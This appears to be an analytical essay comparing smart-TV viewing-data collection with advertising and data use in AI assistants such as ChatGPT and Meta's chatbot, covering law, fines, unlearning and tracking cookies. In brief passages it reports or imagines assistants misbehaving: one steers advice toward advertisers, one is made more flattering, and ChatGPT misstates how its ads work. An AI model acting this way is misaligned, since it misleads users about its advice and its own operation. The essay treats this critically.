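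Differences in law are the most likely reason Meta left out the EU, Britain and South Korea, because the company, the product and the financial incentive were much the same everywhere. The EU's Digital Markets Act also stops the largest platforms, including Meta, from combining personal data across their services without consent.

A strict law alone may not be enough. Meta did not exempt Brazil, even though its data protection law closely resembles the GDPR. The places Meta did exempt had both strict laws and a record of enforcing them. South Korea's regulator, for example, fined Meta about $15 million in 2024 for using information about people's religion, politics and sexuality in advertising.

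OpenAI's decision to launch advertising in Europe without personalisation points the same way.

Both decisions applied at launch, and companies often begin cautiously. It is unclear whether all of Meta's exclusions still apply at the end of 2026. If Meta has since extended the policy to Europe and asked people to opt in, the law would still have changed what it did. Extending the policy without asking would make the delay look more like caution about timing.

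### Would the television remedies work on an assistant?

Notice could work better on AI assistants than it did on televisions. A television maker usually explains ACR once, during setup, when the owner wants to watch something. When Helen mentions her operation, an assistant's maker could tell her that it may use the conversation for advertising. But the company could word that message to reassure her, so a regulator would need to check the wording as well as the timing.

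Express consent would have to work differently for AI assistants than for smart TVs. Vizio must ask before it collects viewing data, but an assistant has to receive a message to answer it. Consent would therefore have to cover what the company does with the message after that, with separate choices for advertising, training and long-term memory. A user also cannot consent on behalf of people she describes, such as her manager or former husband.

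A company can delete stored conversations and advertising profiles fairly easily, just as it can erase a programme's line from a viewing log. Removing a conversation from a trained model is harder, because training on it slightly changes a very large number of values inside the model, and those values also reflect everything else in the training data.

The reliable way to remove a conversation from a model is to train the model again without it, which is extremely expensive for a leading model. A company can reduce the cost by training separate parts of the model on separate portions of the data, so that it has to retrain only one part, but it must set this up before training. Other methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces the unwanted material. Researchers have sometimes recovered it with a little further training, so these methods may only hide it.

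Regulators can order a company to delete the whole model. The FTC did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures, and European data protection authorities said in 2024 that they could order the same. A regulator might hesitate to order this for a model that hundreds of millions of people use, but for advertising it could order the company to delete only the profiles and the much smaller models that choose advertisements.

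Audits matter more for assistants than for televisions, because an assistant's network traffic reveals less about what it does. An auditor with access to the company's systems could check whether the advertising software still uses a deleted chat, or whether training made the assistant favour a sponsor. The Digital Services Act would be a better model than Vizio's unpublished assessments, since it requires the largest services to publish their audit reports.

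Fines would need to be much larger than Vizio's. A fine of 20 cents for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying would be $220 million, or about 40 days of advertising revenue at the $2 billion annual rate, and an American case would cover only some of those people. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. On OpenAI's projected $35 billion, that would be $1.4 billion, more than its advertising is likely to bring in this year.

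The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, although the company may agree to pay in a settlement. Companies face larger penalties for violating an existing order. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating it.

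## Is the history of televisions a good guide to AI assistants?

The history of televisions is a good guide to how a company finds new uses for data once advertisers are paying for it. It does not predict secrecy well, because OpenAI and Meta announced that they would use conversations for advertising before they started. Search engines and social networks are closer comparisons for most of what assistants do with advertising.

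### Which steps have assistants taken?

The table divides the television history into eight steps, most of them from Vizio's case.

| Step | Televisions | AI assistants by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature presented as a benefit | Vizio's "Smart Interactivity" | Partly taken |
| Collection on by default | Vizio, until 2017 | Taken in the United States; OpenAI avoided it in Europe |
| Installation on products already in use | Vizio's remote update in 2014 | Taken, but with public notice |
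| Uses that widen | From measurement to cross-device targeting in about two years | Taken within seven months |
| Discovery by outsiders | Testers and journalists, 2015 | Avoided for the advertising, taken for some of the tracking |
| A small penalty | 20 cents per set | Not yet reached, as far as is publicly known |
| Better notices | After lawsuits | Taken early, with gaps |
| Incomplete opt-outs | Traffic that continued on some sets in 2026 | Partly taken |

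OpenAI labels its advertisements as advertisements, so it has avoided the worst of the first step. But ChatGPT's memory partly resembles Vizio's Smart Interactivity. People keep memory on to avoid repeating themselves, and OpenAI can now also use it to choose advertisements. OpenAI names "past chats and memory" in its advertising settings, whereas Vizio's menu did not mention viewing data.

Whether users get personalised advertisements by default depends on where they live. In the American trial, users received them unless they opted out, according to AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were*. Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) found that, in the EU, OpenAI's privacy policy relies on consent for personalised advertisements. For advertisements based on the current chat, it relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent.

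When companies added advertising to products already in use, assistants could contain more of a user's history than televisions did. When Vizio put ACR on an old set in 2014, it had no earlier viewing log for that household. Some ChatGPT accounts were more than three years old when advertising arrived, and could contain conversations from that entire period.

OpenAI then quickly widened its use of data for advertising. On 16 January 2026 it said it would start by basing advertisements on the current conversation, though it also mentioned a switch to turn personalisation on or off. By the launch on 9 February it was also matching advertisements to past chats. The first advertisers complained that they received little data, according to Perloff in *OpenAI’s First Advertisers Can’t Prove ChatGPT Ads Work*. By the end of August they could track sales and upload customer lists.

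Vizio began with measurement and added targeting later, while ChatGPT had targeting from the first day and added most of its measurement afterwards. Each company ended up using the same records for measurement and targeting.

Cox (2026) explains in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* that an advertiser can upload a customer list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI compares with its users' details. The advertiser can target the people on the list only if there are at least 25,000 matches, and can otherwise use it only to exclude people. That minimum prevents an advertiser from using a list to single out one household, which is roughly what OpenAI promised when it said it would prevent narrow targeting.

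### What outsiders found

ChatGPT carried advertisements openly, but outsiders discovered some of the tracking behind them. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, Buchodi (2026) traced a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser stores and sends back, from ChatGPT to other companies' websites.

While someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI links an identifier to the person's account and stores it in the browser for a year. When the person later visits a site that uses OpenAI's advertising pixel, OpenAI receives the identifier from the browser, along with details of the page. OpenAI can therefore connect a visit to a furniture shop's website with a ChatGPT account. Buchodi's phone sent OpenAI the same identifier from 12 commercial sites, including Wayfair and Eventbrite.

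The test has limits. Buchodi observed this in Chrome on Android, and only about one in five ChatGPT sessions set up the link. Browsers on iPhones block such cookies. It is also unclear from the recordings whether OpenAI used the visits to choose advertisements or only to count sales.

The cookie could make one of OpenAI's opt-outs incomplete. OpenAI asks for separate permission to use analytics cookies and marketing cookies, and it classes this one as analytics. Someone who accepted analytics cookies but refused marketing cookies would apparently still get it. Buchodi asked OpenAI about this, and its support team replied but didn't answer the question. The vague label "analytics" may be hiding an advertising function, as "Enhanced Viewing Service" did on Hisense televisions.

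Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish institute, studied nine assistants and found that rejecting non-essential cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because some outside services do not belong to advertising or tracking companies, and the team counted Google's tracking services as outside ones even on Google's own assistant.

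ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, also criticised an earlier report from the institute as more dramatic than its evidence. The institute had conceded that it had no evidence of trackers reading conversations.

The known legal cases are still at the complaint stage. Bekos and colleagues mention class actions accusing OpenAI and Perplexity of passing details of conversations to outside trackers. In October 2025, 36 campaign groups asked the FTC to stop Meta from using chats for advertising, according to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025). Meta, which is already under an FTC order, went ahead with the plan in December.

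### Why assistants might follow

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in the week ChatGPT's advertising trial began. DT Next reprinted her *New York Times* essay as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig does not think advertising is immoral, and she expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its principles. She worried about later versions because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

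Hitzig's precedent is Facebook, which once promised users control of their data and a vote on changes to its policies. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the FTC found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving people more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains how such pressure might work. Advertising incentives "tend to expand over time as they become integrated into revenue targets", blurring boundaries that were once clear. This can happen without anyone deciding to break a promise. A team that must raise advertising revenue by a fifth might give ads a slightly better position on the screen or collect a little more data, and next year's team starts from there.

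In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* (2025), Barcay, the director of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, imagines where this could lead. A young woman asks an assistant how to impress in a job interview, and it starts by advising her on what to wear. That is reasonable advice, but the assistant might have learned to steer towards clothes because fashion shops spend more on advertising than career advisers do. She could not tell whether this was why it gave the advice.

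Privacy campaigners have made similar arguments. John Davisson of EPIC accused Meta of "industrial-scale privacy abuses" through a chatbot that "pretends to be your friend". Zach Edwards, whose company collects data on online advertising, told Cox that OpenAI was "boiling the frog", meaning that it was making changes gradually and hoping users would not notice.

So far, events support only part of Hitzig's forecast. OpenAI has given advertisers more ways to use data, but audits have not found sponsors influencing the answers. Her claim that OpenAI was already making ChatGPT more flattering to attract daily users rests on press reports, and OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but Anthropic sells a rival product and benefits if people distrust ChatGPT's advertisements.

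### Why they might not

OpenAI's main answer is that it would lose more than it gained by abusing people's trust. Advertising will probably supply at most 3% of its revenue this year, and most of the rest comes from customers who could stop paying for the product. By contrast, by the time Vizio's advertising business had matured, its platform made nearly all of the company's gross profit.

Trust can also make advertising more profitable. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *Thrad* (2026), argues that people who trust a chatbot are more likely to buy something overpriced or unnecessary. OpenAI's argument is therefore most convincing for abuses that users would notice.

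The other arguments concern choice. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's advertisements can switch to another assistant in a minute, and several have no advertising, while the owner of a television would have to buy a new one. ChatGPT's users can also see the advertisements, whereas viewers cannot see their television sending a fingerprint of what they watch.

OpenAI also argues that advertising lets people who cannot pay use better AI. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) gives this some support with an economic model of a single company that sells several plans. In the model, a company that relies on subscriptions alone leaves some people with no useful service, partly because a good cheap plan would tempt its premium customers to switch. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve those people.

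In the same model, however, paying customers lose. Suppose Ann values an ad-free premium plan at $30 a month and a cheaper plan, which costs $8, at $18. The cheaper plan would leave her $10 better off, so the company can charge at most $20 for premium before she switches. If advertisements reduce the cheaper plan's value to her to $14, it leaves her only $6 better off, and the company can charge $24 for the same premium plan.

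The model leaves out competition, which would limit that price rise. Ji and colleagues also found conditions in which a moderate limit on advertising is better for consumers overall than either a ban or no limit. Their result supports having some advertising, but not every use of data that might make it more profitable.

Hitzig accepts that advertising can widen access but rejects the idea that the only alternative is to exclude people who can't pay. She suggests that businesses using AI to replace skilled labour could pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas and poorer households. A surcharge on AI could work, but governments would probably have to require it, since a company that was the only one to add it would risk losing business customers to its rivals.

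### How hard is it to leave?

Leaving an assistant is easy today but may become harder. Jazlan and colleagues distinguish facts that people ask an assistant to save from facts that it infers from past chats. Users can copy the saved facts to a rival fairly easily, but the inferred ones are harder to move because users may not know what they are.

Someone who switches AI assistants after six weeks loses little, but after six years they might be leaving one that has stored their medical history, their writing style and the names of everyone in their family. Television owners lose no such history when they buy a new set, though the new set costs money and will probably have ACR too.

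Advertising might also discourage people from building up this memory. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if their assistant introduced advertisements. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but if many did, advertising would give them less reason to stay with their assistant.

Easy switching is therefore a better argument about the next year or two than about the next ten.

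### Can users see what is happening?

Users can see an advertisement but not the profile behind it. Meta's version is especially hard to trace because the advertisement appears later, on Facebook or Instagram, with nothing to connect it to the chat. Users could see Buchodi's cookie only by examining the browser's traffic.

Asking an assistant about its advertising may not produce a correct answer. When an AdExchanger reporter asked ChatGPT why no advertisements had appeared, it replied that they were shown only on mobile phones. OpenAI said this was wrong.

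Visibility probably protects people from the crudest changes, such as too many advertisements or unlabelled ones that are obviously out of place. It protects them much less from new uses of old conversations, the part of the television history that seems most likely to repeat.

### Will rivals without advertising last?

The clearest difference between the two markets at the moment is that consumers have more choice among AI assistants. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, found no advertisements in the Gemini app, Claude or Perplexity on 6 December 2026, whereas most of the big television brands had put ACR in their sets.

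But Zoltan also reports that Google is recruiting someone to bring advertising to Gemini. Hitzig points out that Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT and makes money differently, so its example may not show that a free service on ChatGPT's scale can do without advertising. And if the good assistants without advertisements all cost $20 a month, they won't protect people who can't afford that.

### Do promises bind?

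Companies can usually change a promise going forward if they do so openly. OpenAI's advertising promises are in blog posts and help pages. Markey noted that the company announced its advertising trial only a few weeks after denying it was testing advertisements. The denial may have been true when OpenAI made it, but users could learn little from it about what would happen next.

Vizio's duty to ask for consent has lasted since 2017 because it is in a court order. Hitzig wants something similarly binding for assistants, such as a board of independent experts and users' representatives with authority over which conversations a company may use for advertising. She also suggests having a cooperative control the data, as the Swiss organisation MIDATA does with its members' health records. Either would make it harder for a company to quietly change how it uses conversations. OpenAI has little commercial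 reason to give up control over them voluntarily.

### Are search and social media better comparisons?

Search is a better comparison than television for the advertisements themselves. People type what they want into a search engine, and advertisers bid to appear beside the results, much as they do in ChatGPT. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that advertising is really the only way to make money from search, and predicts that AI search will follow Google.

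Both sides can find some support in the history of search. Google has kept advertisements separate from its ordinary results for more than 20 years. But more than a decade ago it stopped shading the advertisements in a coloured box, which made them easier to mistake for results.

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, cites research on search results for product reviews as a warning about advertising. The researchers found that search engines struggled with pages designed to rank highly. This is a slightly different problem, because the pressure came from outside websites seeking free traffic, and an assistant without advertising could have it too.

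Search is a poor comparison when an assistant gives a single answer. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, point out that AI output is personalised, changes each time and often has no clear source. A searcher can skip a sponsored link and read the next result, but someone reading an assistant's advice has no other results to compare it with.

For data, social media is a better comparison than television. Facebook and ChatGPT both have user accounts, long personal histories and tracking code on other companies' sites. OpenAI has also followed Facebook in offering advertisers custom audiences. PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self serve expands* quotes an observer who noted that Facebook's next step was "lookalike" audiences, which find people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. ChatGPT did not seem to have these yet.

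These comparisons have already led to one correct prediction. Before OpenAI introduced advertisements, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* recommended taking the company's lack of interest in advertising "with a pinch of salt", because search engines, Facebook and Instagram had all begun without it.

Television is still the best comparison for how companies add data collection to a product people already own, give the setting a vague name, and leave outsiders to find out whether turning it off works. It is little help in understanding advertising inside advice, because televisions don't give advice.

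### How much can one industry's history prove?

Vizio's case shows that a company can collect sensitive data by default for three years, pay a small penalty and then build a larger business with consent. We cannot tell from one industry how often this happens.

A single case adds little evidence, as a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows. If something has happened in *s* of *n* cases, and we knew nothing beforehand, the chance that it happens in the next one is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). That chance is one half with no cases, and two thirds if we count television as one case out of one. Even two thirds is too high, because the formula applies only if nobody picked the case for its result, and people discuss televisions because their history went badly.

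The eight steps are also partly a composite of what different companies did. Samsung asked for consent, though badly, and Apple says its streaming box has no ACR.

Gmail's history is evidence on the other side. From 2004, Google scanned people's email to choose advertisements, and many people objected. In 2017 it stopped doing so, but continued to show advertisements in the free service. Google could use other information to choose them, so it may have lost little by stopping. But Gmail, like an assistant, held years of private writing that people were reluctant to leave behind, and Google gave up one use of that data instead of adding another.
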